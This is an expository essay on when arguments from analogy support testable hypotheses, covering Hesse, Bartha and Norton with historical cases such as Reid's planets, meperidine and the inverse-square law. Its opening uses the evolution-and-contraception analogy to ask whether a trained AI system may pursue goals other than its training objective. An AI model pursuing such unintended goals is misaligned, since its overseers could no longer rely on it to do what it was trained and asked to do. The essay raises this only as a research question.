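# Whether loose analogies can ground testable hypotheses in science and AI alignment

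## What an argument from analogy claims and what a hypothesis needs

An argument from analogy starts from two things that are alike in some known ways and concludes that they are probably alike in a further way. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence use one such argument based on human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans by favouring traits that helped their ancestors reproduce, yet many people use contraception. Engineers shape an AI system by training it to score well on some measure. Does the human case give any reason to think that the trained system will end up pursuing something other than the score?

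Answers range from "a strong reason" to "none at all". Part of the disagreement is about biology and computing, and part is about what kind of support a comparison can give a claim. Philosophers of science have long studied the second question, using cases much older than AI. Their vocabulary is easier to apply once the two processes being compared are clear.

### Selection and training

*Natural selection* is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common in a population because of their effects on survival and reproduction. Suppose that beetles living on brown soil inherit their colour from their parents, and that birds catch the green ones more often than the brown ones. Brown beetles then leave more descendants than green ones, so their share of the population rises from one generation to the next without any beetle changing colour or anyone choosing the outcome.

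Counting only an animal's own offspring misses part of this, because a gene can also spread when its bearers help relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. Biologists therefore use *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' reproduction. Help to a relative counts in proportion to relatedness, which is one half for a full sibling and one eighth for a first cousin. In the simplest models, a gene for helping spreads when $rb > c$, where $r$ is the relatedness, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and $c$ is the number the helper gives up. An animal that forgoes one offspring so that a full sister can raise three more increases its inclusive fitness, since half of three is more than one. A person who uses contraception to stay childless and does not help relatives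 have more children contributes almost nothing by this measure.

The other side of the comparison is the *neural network*, the kind of program behind most current AI systems. It turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers choose the layout of the layers but do not set the parameters by hand. Most parameters start at random values, and training adjusts them to values that work.

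"Work" needs a definition that a computer can calculate. The *loss function*, which is the measure of error that training reduces, provides one. In the first phase of training, a language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible word fragment). If it gave probability $p$ to the word that came next, its loss on that word is $-\ln p$. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. In later phases, engineers often give the model a reward for a whole answer or a finished task, and training then increases the reward.

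*Gradient descent* is the training method that repeatedly shifts every parameter of a model in the direction that most reduces its error. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, which tell how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Each step moves the parameters a short way against the slopes:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. For example, a model with one parameter $w$ might predict $2w$ where the right answer is 6, with the squared error as its loss. At $w = 1$ the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to 2.6 and reduces the loss to 0.64. A second step moves $w$ to 2.92 and reduces the loss to about 0.03. Training a large model uses the same procedure with billions of slopes at once, which the computer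 estimates from a small batch of examples at each step.

### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reduces arguments from analogy to a short form:

1. Two systems, *S* and *T*, are known to be alike in some ways.
2. Beyond these likenesses, *S* has a feature *Q*.
3. So *T* has *Q* as well, or something close to it.

*S* is the *source*, the better-known system the argument starts from, and *T* is the *target*, the less-known system it is about. In the contraception argument, the source is human evolution and the target is AI training. The inferred feature is a gap between what the process favoured and what its product pursues.

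The form of an argument from analogy never guarantees its conclusion, and how well the argument supports it varies enormously. In a strong case, engineers can work out the stresses in a twisted beam by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for an ideal fluid and for torsion have the same mathematical structure. Within the limits of the idealisation, they can apply a value measured in the water to the beam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places an argument published by the philosopher Thomas Reid in 1785 at the weak end. Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and take their light from it as the Earth does, that several have moons, and that some turn on an axis. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they too have living inhabitants.

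The philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced a way of laying out such arguments in 1966, with one column for each system. Reid's argument, applied to Mars, looks like this:

| Earth (source) | | Mars (target) |
|---|:---:|---|
| orbits the sun | ↔ | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | ↔ | has moons |
| revolves on its axis | ↔ | revolves on its axis |
| is subject to gravity | ↔ | is subject to gravity |
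| ↕ *vertical relation* | | ↕ *vertical relation, if the same one holds* |
| supports life | ⇒ | may support life |

(The moons of Mars are a modern addition: astronomers discovered them only in 1877.)

The arrows between the columns mark what Hesse called *horizontal relations*, the similarities and differences between matching items in the two systems. The arrows within a column mark *vertical relations*, the causal, logical or statistical connections in one system between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. The double arrow in the last row marks the inference.

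Reid listed similarities but did not state a vertical relation connecting them to life. He connected rotation with a succession of day and night, but he did not explain how day and night, a moon, or an orbit affects whether anything lives on a planet. An analogy that lists similarities without stating a vertical relation that should hold in both systems is a *loose analogy*. Even if the list is long and every item on it is true, a reader cannot tell whether the items are relevant to the conclusion.

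A fair table also has to show where the two systems differ. The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied the terms in 1921. The *positive analogy* consists of the known similarities between source and target, and the *negative analogy* consists of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that the target is not yet known to have or lack, and the inferred feature comes from this group. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces Hesse's simplest illustration, a table for considering whether there are humans on the moon. Earth and the moon are both spherical, which is positive analogy. Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none, which is negative analogy. Earth has humans, and the matching cell for the moon holds a question mark.

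In these terms, the bare form expands to the claim that *Q* plausibly holds of the target because of the positive analogy and despite the negative one. The rows of the table are easy to fill in for evolution and AI training. Both processes make many small changes according to a measure of success, and both produce systems whose workings nobody designed in detail. They differ in that selection changes the make-up of a population, while gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters directly. It is harder to say what the vertical relation might be and whether it holds on both sides.

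### Suggesting, making plausible, confirming

A scientist can use an analogy to think of a hypothesis, to argue that a hypothesis deserves attention, or to argue that it is true. People who call an analogy "useful" or "misleading" may have any of these uses in mind, and an analogy must meet very different standards for each.

An analogy has to meet almost no requirements to suggest a hypothesis, since a good idea may come from anywhere. Nineteenth-century physicists who studied spectral lines, the separate wavelengths that a glowing substance gives off, thought of atoms as something like tuning forks. So they searched for groups of lines whose frequencies fitted the pattern of a vibrating body. Quantum theory later explained the lines entirely differently, but the comparison had still guided their search, and some of what they discovered stood out because it did not fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia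 of Philosophy also describes how an unproductive analogy can take hold of a field, with researchers continuing to produce data that conform to it. A comparison can thus direct research for decades without anyone having shown that it supports a particular conclusion. Bartha distinguishes this broad role, in which an analogy behaves like a metaphor and its meaning shifts as concepts change, from the narrow role of supporting a single argument, which requires terms with fixed meanings.

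A hypothesis is *plausible* if it has enough support, before any test, to be worth investigating. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar to morphine in structure, for their effect on spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that the drug might share morphine's narcotic effects. This gave him a reason to run further tests but did not show that meperidine relieved pain. Trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans later showed that it did. Bartha regards this kind of support as most valuable where ordinary evidence is scarce, either because the hypothesis is new or because, as in archaeology, researchers have no direct way to test it.

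*Confirming* a hypothesis means raising its probability by means of evidence, and here there is a logical obstacle. On the Bayesian account, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, evidence $E$ confirms hypothesis $H$ relative to background knowledge $K$ when

$$\Pr(H \mid E \cdot K) > \Pr(H \mid K)$$

$H$ must be more probable with $E$ added to the background knowledge $K$ than without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three difficulties with using an analogy as $E$. First, it is unclear whether a whole comparison fits into one proposition. Second, even if it does, the facts in it are usually already known. For example, $K$ already includes the fact that Mars orbits the sun, so adding it again doesn't change the probability of $H$. Third, analogies often introduce a hypothesis so new that it has no earlier probability to raise.

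The objection that the evidence is already known is weaker in some cases. Schaumann's observation of curved tails was new evidence about the target, so a Bayesian can count it in the usual way, and the comparison with morphine explains why it matters. Reid had no new observation of his target, and neither does someone who compares evolution with AI training using familiar facts about both. Such a person cannot simply become more confident by thinking about the comparison. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule for raising confidence without new evidence can be led to accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

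Some Bayesians avoid this problem by using analogy to set a hypothesis's starting probability. Wesley Salmon held that later observations can lift a hypothesis above its rivals only if its starting probability is high enough, and that analogy is one of the main ways to show that it is. Others allow people to revise their starting probabilities when they notice a good analogy, and admit that no rule governs the revision. Salmon's proposal claims less and is easier to defend, since it uses analogy only to show that a hypothesis is plausible enough to consider and relies on tests to choose among the rivals.

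### Two senses of "plausible"

The word "plausible" is also ambiguous. In one sense, it means a degree of probability. John Stuart Mill took this view in the nineteenth century, arguing that every resemblance between two things, unless it is known to be irrelevant, makes it more probable that they share a further feature. Plausibility then increases with the number of relevant resemblances.

In the other sense, which philosophers call *modal*, a plausible hypothesis is one that has passed a first screening: it is not merely possible but merits serious work. Mathematicians mostly use the word this way. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The analogy succeeds if it leads someone to look for a proof, and nobody needs to know exactly how probable the conjecture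 is.

Charles Darwin seems to have had both senses in mind. In a letter of May 1860 he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that he would therefore test whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. Some scholars reject this reading of his method. No fixed rule converts one sense into the other. A Bayesian may assign a hypothesis a definite probability because it has passed the screening, but that probability does not explain why it passed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

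Someone may accept that the contraception example is reason enough to examine trained systems for unintended goals without accepting any claim about how likely such goals are. An estimate of 10 or 90 per cent needs further support.

### Plausible and testable

A hypothesis must not only pass the screening but also be *testable*, which means it must forbid, or make improbable, some outcome that people can observe and that a rival hypothesis allows. A hypothesis can have either property without the other.

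Reid's suggestion that other planets may have inhabitants was somewhat plausible, because they resemble the inhabited Earth in a few large respects, but no one could test it in his day. No telescope of 1785 could show whether anything lived on Saturn, and a planet that looked barren from Earth would have been consistent with both Reid's view and his opponents'. His wording made the claim even harder to test, since finding that one planet has no inhabitants doesn't refute the claim that planets *may* have them. Spacecraft have since made it possible to test claims about life on Mars, at least definite ones, such as that microbes live in the soil at a particular landing site.

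A century before Reid, the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens offered the opposite case. After discovering a moon of Saturn, he inferred that Saturn had no others, because one moon for the Earth, four for Jupiter and one for Saturn made six. Six was the number of known planets and also a "perfect" number, equal to the sum of its smaller divisors (1 + 2 + 3). Nothing known about planets connected the properties of the number six with how many moons they have. The hypothesis was still an excellent one to test, because a single further moon would refute it, and Giovanni Cassini found one in 1671.

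## When a similarity supports a hypothesis

Huygens had a definite hypothesis about Saturn's moons and a list of matching numbers, but no reason to think the match mattered. Philosophers disagree about what such a reason must be. Schaumann's inference from morphine to meperidine is a useful case for comparing their accounts because later trials proved him right. Before the trials, his only evidence was the similarity in chemical structure and the curved tails of his mice, and the accounts differ on whether that was enough and why.

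### Mill: counting resemblances

Mill judged an argument from analogy by weighing the known similarities against the known differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave a formula by which two things that agree in nine of ten compared properties have a 0.9 probability of agreeing in any other. His only condition was that the person comparing them must already know both well, because ten properties are weak evidence if thousands remain unexamined. A botanist can apply the formula to a newly discovered plant because botanists know so much about plants in general.

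In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod worked out the reasoning behind such a rule. He treated the source's known properties as a random sample of all its properties, like balls drawn from an urn. If the target shares most of the sampled properties, it probably shares most of the rest.

But nobody knows how to count the properties that the balls represent. "Has a moon" could be one property or a dozen, depending on whether the moon's size, distance and speed count separately, so the ratio could be almost anything. The draw isn't random either, since people who favour the conclusion look for similarities and opponents look for differences.

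Counting similarities also doesn't show whether they are relevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans of the same colour with line segments of the same length. "Same colour as" and "same length as" follow the same logical rules. For example, if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* matches *c*. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect the same of equal line segments. This example doesn't count against Mill, because he excluded resemblances known to be irrelevant. But the argument then depends mostly on knowing what is relevant, and counting doesn't provide that knowledge.

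Mill's rule gives little support to Schaumann's argument. Schaumann had examined few properties of a new compound and relied mainly on the tail reaction, which the rule would count as one similarity, the same as a shared colour or melting point.

### Hesse: a causal link

Hesse emphasized the connections between features within the source. She first required similarities that people can observe without a theory, such as the likeness between an echo and a reflection. In the source, the shared features must also be causally linked to the feature being inferred, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of link holds in the target. Finally, an analogy fails her test if someone has shown that the target lacks the source's essential properties or causal relations.

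The history of heat illustrates Hesse's last requirement. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid, whose total quantity stays constant. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work, so its quantity does not stay constant. Hesse held that this made the analogy unacceptable, because constant quantity was central to the theory of fluid flow.

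Schaumann's analogy meets these requirements on a generous reading. A curved tail is easy to observe. Morphine causes both the curve and pain relief, and although the curve does not cause the relief, Hesse required only "a tendency to co-occurrence". The two molecules differed, but nobody had shown that the differences mattered.

Her requirements also exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including a crooked path, swift motion and conduction by metals. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. Franklin knew that the twelve properties and the attraction occurred together in the laboratory, but he knew of no causal link between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still regards such an argument as plausible, because a strong correlation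 can be enough when the cause is unknown.

The requirement about essential differences is also too blunt. A rectangle and a box differ in their number of dimensions, an essential difference in geometry, but the comparison between the square and the cube is still a good one. Whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn, and Hesse applied her test to the two systems without considering it.

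### Gentner: matching structure

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed *structure mapping*, the most influential psychological theory of how people find and judge analogies. On her account, people match relations more than simple features. They compare the solar system with an atom because one thing goes round another in both, although the sun and an atomic nucleus look nothing alike. They also prefer matches in which relations form a connected system, such as when one relation causes another. Gentner and her colleagues built a program, the structure-mapping engine, which scores possible matches in this way.

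A high score for structural similarity does not justify a conclusion, because the score measures how well the relations match and ignores whether they make the conclusion more or less likely. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Christopher McKay argued from them in 1993 that Mars might have had simple life. Present-day Mars is freezing, like the lakes, so it matches them more completely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life harder, so the argument for life is stronger for ancient Mars, despite the weaker match.

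The difficulty is simpler still with meperidine. Morphine was known to cause both the curved tail and pain relief, but Schaumann knew only that meperidine caused the curved tail. Structure mapping explains why someone would think that meperidine might also relieve pain, but trials had to test whether it did.

### Bartha: a stated connection

In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) restates and defends his articulation model, which he first published in 2010. The model has two principles. A *prior association* is an explicit connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. *Potential for generalization* means there is no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could extend to the target.

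The connection between the similarity and the hypothesis can be causal, but it doesn't have to be. It can run from shared causes to a predicted effect. For example, adrenaline raises the heart rate in both animals and humans, and beta-blockers slow animal hearts by blocking the receptors for adrenaline, so they should slow human hearts too. The connection can also run from shared effects to a common explanation or from a tool's form to its function, or it can be only a statistical association.

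In mathematics the connection is a proof. Take rectangles with sides $x$ and $y$ and a fixed perimeter, so that $x + y = c$. The area is

$$A = x(c - x)$$

and its slope, $c - 2x$, is zero at $x = c/2$. The largest rectangle is therefore a square. The proof uses a formula for perimeter, a formula for area, the fixed perimeter and a theorem about maxima. Boxes have matching formulas for surface area and volume, and there is a matching theorem for functions of two variables. Every ingredient of the proof has a counterpart, so the conjecture about the cube deserves an attempt at proof.

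Bartha calls such ingredients *critical factors*. An analogy passes his test only if the target is known to share at least one critical factor and is not known to lack any. A factor that nobody has checked does not block the argument. Passing the test makes the conclusion plausible only in the modal sense and does not give it any particular probability.

In his review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, the book in which Bartha introduced the model, Easwaran at first worried about how lenient this test is, but an argument about used cars largely reassured him. Suppose a buyer knows that car A is a red 2006 Toyota Prius and has not ruled it out, but knows only that car B is a red Toyota. If A might be the best choice, so might B, because for all she knows B is just like A.

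The same reasoning works for drugs. A pharmacologist who knew about morphine only what Schaumann knew about meperidine, its general structure and its effect on tails, would be wrong to dismiss the idea that morphine relieves pain, since it does. Schaumann was in the same position with meperidine, so he would have been wrong to dismiss the idea that meperidine relieves pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a remaining worry that this justification proves too much, because the model may accept too many analogies.

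Schaumann's analogy passes Bartha's test more easily than it passes Hesse's. The critical factor is the tail reaction, which had so far always accompanied pain relief, but the evidence for that link came from only one drug.

### Norton: one fact for both systems

The philosopher of science John Norton denies that any general test for good analogies is possible. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he holds that particular facts justify each inductive inference, so an analogy is good to the extent that some fact, which he calls the *fact of analogy*, covers both systems and supports the inference from one to the other.

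His leading example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. In 1610 Galileo saw bright points on the dark side of the line that divides lunar day from night. As the sunlit area advanced, it joined them. On Earth the rising sun lights mountain peaks while the plains below are still dark, so he inferred that the points were peaks, and he estimated their height fairly well. The inference relied on light travelling in straight lines and casting shadows the same way in both places. The Earth was only another example of an uneven body lit from one side, so its other similarities to the moon did not matter.

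For meperidine, the covering fact would have to be something like "drugs that curve the tails of mice in this way act on the nervous system as morphine does". Norton allows such a fact to be a somewhat risky conjecture. In 1934, though, the evidence for it was the behaviour of morphine. Pharmacologists did not find the receptors on which both drugs act until the 1970s, after doctors had been prescribing meperidine for decades.

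### Reid's planets

All four accounts can explain why Schaumann was right to run his trials, although they differ on how much credit he deserves. However, they lead to different conclusions about Reid's argument for life on other planets.

Thomas Reid argued that other planets may have life because they resemble Earth in several ways. Mill appears to have rejected this argument because people knew so few of the planetary properties that might be relevant. In 1933, the philosopher Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" because its conclusion was modest. Both drew on standard textbook guidelines, which hold that ignorance weakens an analogy and that a modest conclusion makes it easier to accept, but don't specify how to weigh one against the other.

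Hesse's causal requirement excludes some of the similarities on Reid's list. Sunlight counts because it has an obvious causal link with life on Earth, but moons don't count until someone identifies such a link for them. The remaining analogy is weak, but it may still be admissible under her rules, since nobody in 1785 had shown that the planets lacked anything essential to life.

The result of Bartha's test changes as knowledge grows. An advocate who named sunlight as a critical factor could have passed it in 1785. Easwaran traces how later discoveries affected the argument. It lost much of its force when Mars turned out to lack an atmosphere and liquid water, which life on Earth needs. It regained some when researchers found that Mars had both several billion years ago. Organisms living in Antarctic ice and rock showed that cold alone does not rule out life. If life began in tide pools,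 the moons of Mars may matter after all, because they are too small to have raised tides there. Reid's analogy gave researchers a series of definite questions, though it did not settle any of them.

On Norton's account, the inference would need a fact about which conditions produce life, and that fact would have to apply to both Earth and Mars. Nobody knew such a fact in Reid's time and nobody knows one now, so the account offers no warrant for the inference. The philosophers disagree partly because they wanted different things from the argument. Mill wanted a probability, Hesse and Bartha wanted to know whether the hypothesis deserved serious inquiry, and Norton wanted a justification for believing it.

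### Can there be general criteria?

Norton's case against general criteria starts from *bare analogy*, his name for the short form of the argument, which has no vertical relation. Whales resemble fish in many ways, but they have no gills and lay no eggs. Sound is a wave that needs air or some other medium to travel through. Light is also a wave, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that it needs a medium too, the ether, but this idea lost support after Einstein introduced relativity.

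In 1936 the logician George Joyce proposed a stricter rule, which requires a causal connection between the shared feature and the inferred one. But living under water is causally connected with having gills, so the argument about whales meets the stricter rule and still fails. Hesse added further conditions, and Bartha added more, including five determinants of plausibility for a single type of argument. Norton expects this to go on forever, because each new version still leaves someone to judge part of the case without a rule. In deductive logic, by contrast, anyone who accepts "if A then B" and "A" may infer "B", whatever A and B are about. Norton also says that textbook warnings against "false analogy" don't help, since readers recognise the falsity only because they already know about whales.

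Bartha agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy and denies that he ever offered one. He points out that Norton gives no rule for finding the covering fact either, so both theories fail by the standard of deductive logic. The fair comparison is between the practical guidance each theory gives.

On that comparison, Norton's theory has a gap, because researchers often discover the fact that covers both cases last. Mathematicians can prove a theorem that covers the square, the cube and their counterparts in any number of dimensions, but nobody needs that theorem to see that the conjecture about the cube is promising. The physicists who compared atoms with tuning forks hoped to find a law covering both, but had no separate evidence for one. They could still work out that such a law would imply simple whole-number ratios between the frequencies of hydrogen's spectral lines. In 1871 George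 Johnstone Stoney found ratios involving the numbers 20, 27 and 32, which are not very simple, and many of the lines that the idea required were missing. On Norton's account, the physicists had no warrant for their analogy. Bartha thinks the idea was worth the search and that a theory of analogy should be able to explain why.

Bartha's reply works for the early stage of an inquiry, and Schaumann was at that stage too. Someone without a covering fact can still list what the connection depends on in the source and then look for each item in the target. This requires knowing the subject, as Norton would insist, and the result is only as good as the list. Bartha also leaves some judgements of similarity to "good judgment", which Easwaran thinks comes close to giving up on a model.

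### Does analogy only suggest?

A more sceptical view is that an analogy can give someone an idea but never support it. William Stanley Jevons came close to this view in 1879, when he advised scientists never to settle for mere analogy and to look for the general laws behind it.

The sceptic's best argument is a dilemma, which one of Aristotle's examples illustrates. In the example, the Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians was an evil, so war against neighbours is an evil, and the Athenians should therefore not fight their neighbours the Thebans. If the Athenians have good grounds for the general claim, they can apply it to themselves directly and don't need the Phocian case. If the Phocian war is their only ground, one case is not enough to establish the claim. Either way, the comparison seems to supply the idea but no support for it.

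The first half of the dilemma leaves out laws that are useless without a source case. Todd Davies and Stuart Russell described a simple kind in 1987. Suppose a used car's year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine what it is worth to a certain buyer. This rule doesn't specify the value of any car, but if the buyer knows what one car is worth to her, she can infer that another car matching it on all six points is worth the same.

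Engineers use a law of this kind when they test model ships. In the nineteenth century William Froude found that the relevant quantity was

$$F = \frac{v}{\sqrt{g\,l}}$$

where $v$ is the ship's speed, $l$ the length of its hull and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. When a model and a ship have the same $F$, the resistance that comes from waves and eddies grows with the cube of the length. A 4-metre model moving at 2 metres per second has the same $F$ as a 100-metre ship moving at 10. The ship is 25 times as long, so its resistance of this kind is $25^3$, or 15,625, times the model's. The formula alone does not give the resistance of a new hull. Someone has to tow the model and measure it.

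The sceptic has a stronger case in the other half of the dilemma, where no law is known. Even there, an analogy with a stated connection differs from a lucky idea, because new facts can weaken it before anyone tests the conclusion. If other drugs had made mice's tails curve without relieving pain, Schaumann's conjecture would have lost its support, whereas the same finding would not have mattered if he had simply dreamt the conjecture. But the sceptic is right that this kind of support could not justify giving the drug to patients.

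### From loose to strong

These disputes leave the definition of a loose analogy intact and allow a more exact statement of it. Suppose that someone cites features $P_1, \dots, P_n$, which source and target share, and infers that the target also has the source's feature $Q$. The analogy is *loose* if the argument does not state a vertical relation, whether causal, logical or statistical, that

- connects at least one of the shared features with $Q$ in the source, and
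- should hold in the target too, for a reason that the argument gives.

By this definition, looseness is a property of the argument rather than of the systems compared, so one person's comparison of two systems can be loose while another's is not. A loose analogy can still have a true conclusion. Franklin's argument only just avoids being loose. He relied on a statistical relation, that his twelve properties regularly occurred together with attraction to points, and he expected the same in lightning because everything he had been able to compare so far had matched.

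Stating the relation opens an analogy to criticism but does not make it strong. The paper *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* grades analogies by the role that a generalisation covering both systems plays in them. In a weak analogy, such as the one between atoms and tuning forks, researchers only hope that the generalisation holds. In a strong one, such as Froude's, they have confirmed it independently, and it is precise enough to convert a measurement of the source into a value for the target.

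Medical research on mice often falls between these grades, and researchers can sometimes strengthen the analogy by changing the source. In spinal muscular atrophy, a human disease, mutations in a gene called SMN1 cause the nerve cells that control muscles to gradually die. Humans also have up to four copies of an imperfect backup gene, SMN2, and the less working SMN2 a patient has, the faster the cells die. Mice have a single SMN gene and no backup. A mouse with at least one working copy of the gene stays healthy, and one with none dies as an embryo, so the disease never occurs naturally in mice. An argument from ordinary mice to humans would therefore fail, because the two differ in a critical factor. Researchers removed this difference by deleting one copy of the mouse gene and altering the other to resemble human SMN2. The altered mice survive and develop the disease, and experiments on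 them have helped researchers develop treatments for people.

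## Forces postulated by analogy

The researchers who altered the mouse already knew which gene caused the disease, but someone who proposes a new force has less evidence, because nobody has yet measured the force. Joseph Priestley, Hideki Yukawa and Ephraim Fischbach each started from the equation for a known force and assumed that the new force had a similar one. Biologists who believed in a vital force compared it with gravity but did not borrow an equation.

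### Electricity and the hollow shell

Benjamin Franklin noticed that cork balls hanging inside an electrified metal cup did not swing towards its sides. The English chemist Priestley followed this up. According to Revolutionary Players' *Electricity in Warrington*, he confirmed on 21 December 1766 that he could take electricity from the outside of a charged cup but not from the inside. Isaac Newton had proved a similar result for gravity, that a hollow sphere of matter exerts no net pull on an object inside it. Gravity is an *inverse-square* force, which means that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter. In a book of 1767, Priestley asked whether we might infer that "the attraction of electricity is subject to the same laws with that of gravitation".

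To see why the force vanishes, imagine a small charge anywhere inside an evenly charged hollow sphere. A narrow double cone with its point at the charge cuts out one patch of the sphere on each side. A straight line through a sphere meets the surface at the same angle at both ends, so the patches have the same shape, and their areas grow with the square of their distance from the charge. If one patch is three times as far away as the other, it has nine times the area and carries nine times as much electricity. Under an inverse-square law, each bit of that electricity pushes with one ninth of the force, so the two pushes cancel. In general, the push $F$ from a patch at distance $r$ follows the rule

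$$F \propto \frac{\rho \times \alpha r^2}{r^2} = \rho\alpha$$

Here $\rho$ is the charge per unit area and $\alpha$ depends on the width of the cone. The distance drops out, so the near and far patches push equally hard in opposite directions. The same holds for cones in every direction, so the total force is zero. The forces cancel only if the exponent is exactly 2. If the force fell as $1/r^{2.1}$, the nearer patch in the example would push about 12 per cent harder than the farther one, and the charge would move towards the centre.

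The proof in Priestley's source showed only that an inverse-square law implies no force inside the shell, but he needed the converse, that the absence of force implies an inverse-square law. Falconer (2016), in *No actual measurement ... was required*, reports that several electricians raised this objection in the 1780s and also pointed out differences between the two systems. The cup was open rather than a closed sphere, and electricity can move around on metal, whereas the matter in a shell stays where it is. Most electricians accepted the analogy anyway. Goldhaber and Nieto (2008), in *Photon and Graviton Mass Limits*, call it a "speculative leap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Priestley could reasonably claim to have singled out, from the many laws then possible, one that deserved investigation.

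Henry Cavendish tested the inverse-square law for electric force in 1772 and 1773. He put a metal globe inside a hollow metal sphere, joined the two with a wire and electrified them. All the electricity would stay on the outer sphere if the exponent of distance was exactly 2; otherwise some would move along the wire and leave the globe with a surplus or a shortage. Cavendish broke the connection, tested the globe and detected no charge. Allowing for the sensitivity of his instrument, he concluded that the exponent differed from 2 by no more than about 1/50.

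He never published the experiment, and the law is named after Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, who measured the force directly in 1785. Coulomb balanced the repulsion between two charged balls against the twist in a fine wire. With the balls 36 degrees apart, the wire had 36 degrees of twist. At 18 degrees it had 144, and at 8.5 degrees it had 575.5, so halving the distance took roughly four times the force. Falconer (2026) notes in *History, mathematics and physics* that Coulomb published only these three measurements as evidence, all close together. Peter Heering, who reconstructed the experiment in 1992, judged that in practice it could have shown little more than that the exponent lay between 1 and 3. William Snow Harris, a prominent British electrician, argued from the 1830s until his death three decades later that the basic law was not inverse-square.

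Cavendish obtained a much tighter figure than Coulomb, partly because he took more from the analogy. He assumed that the electric force varies as some power of the distance, as gravity does, and asked only which power. The philosopher Jonathan Dorling argued that Cavendish's contemporaries had little reason to accept this assumption. Without it, an experiment with one sphere proves less. Suppose that the electric potential (the energy per unit of charge) at distance $r$ from a small charge is $f(r)/r$. If there is no force inside a sphere of radius $a$, then

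$$f'(a+p) = f'(a-p)$$

for every distance $p$ smaller than $a$. An inverse-square law satisfies this condition because it makes $f'$ constant. But $f'(r) = \cos(r-a)$ satisfies it too, and so do countless other functions that are symmetrical about $a$. To exclude them all by this method, experimenters would need spheres of every size. The form borrowed from gravity removed these alternatives and left a single unknown number.

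Experimenters have been measuring that number ever since. James Clerk Maxwell and his student Donald MacAlister repeated Cavendish's experiment in 1877 with better instruments. In 1936 Plimpton and Lawton used concentric shells with radii of 0.61 and 0.76 metres (*Constraining hidden photons via atomic force microscope measurements and the Plimpton-Lawton experiment*, 2020). They found no voltage between the shells with a detector accurate to about a millionth of a volt. That ruled out a difference larger than about three ten-billionths of the voltage on the outer shell, according to *Probing Minicharged Particles with Tests of Coulomb's Law* (2009). In 1971 Williams, Faller and Hill measured the exponent's departure from 2 as $(2.7 \pm 3.1) \times 10^{-16}$, which is consistent with zero. Richard Crandall did another test in 1983, and Physics World gives the figure.

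| Year | Experimenters | Approximate limit on the exponent's departure from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Cavendish | 0.02 |
| 1877 | Maxwell and MacAlister | 0.00005 |
| 1936 | Plimpton and Lawton | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1971 | Williams, Faller and Hill | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1983 | Crandall | 10⁻¹⁷ |

These tests are partly circular. Ronald Laymon showed that Cavendish and Maxwell both assumed the inverse-square law when they calculated how sensitive their instruments were. The circularity is harmless if each experimenter relies on the law only to the precision that earlier tests had reached, but the experiments look more like refinements of an accepted law than attempts to overthrow it.

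Physicists have also changed the kind of departure they look for, and most now ask whether the photon, the particle of light, has a mass. *Past, Present, and Possible Future Limits on the Photon Rest Mass* explains that if it did, the electric potential would take the form $e^{-\mu r}/r$, where $\mu$ is proportional to the mass. In these terms, the 1971 experiment limits the photon's mass to about $2 \times 10^{-50}$ kilograms, some 45 billion billion times less than an electron's. Nearly four decades later, *Photon and Graviton Mass Limits* still treated the experiment as the landmark laboratory test.

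### Yukawa's heavy particle

The formula with the exponential comes from the theory of the atomic nucleus. Protons repel one another electrically, so some stronger attraction must hold a nucleus together, and it must fade quickly with distance because it has no noticeable effect outside. In the early 1930s Enrico Fermi proposed a theory in which protons and neutrons could interact by exchanging pairs of light particles, but the force came out far too weak. Yukawa (1935), in *On the Interaction of Elementary Particles*, introduced a new field instead, "in analogy with" the electromagnetic one. He wrote its equation in empty space as

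$$\left(\nabla^2 - \frac{1}{c^2}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial t^2} - \lambda^2\right)U = 0$$

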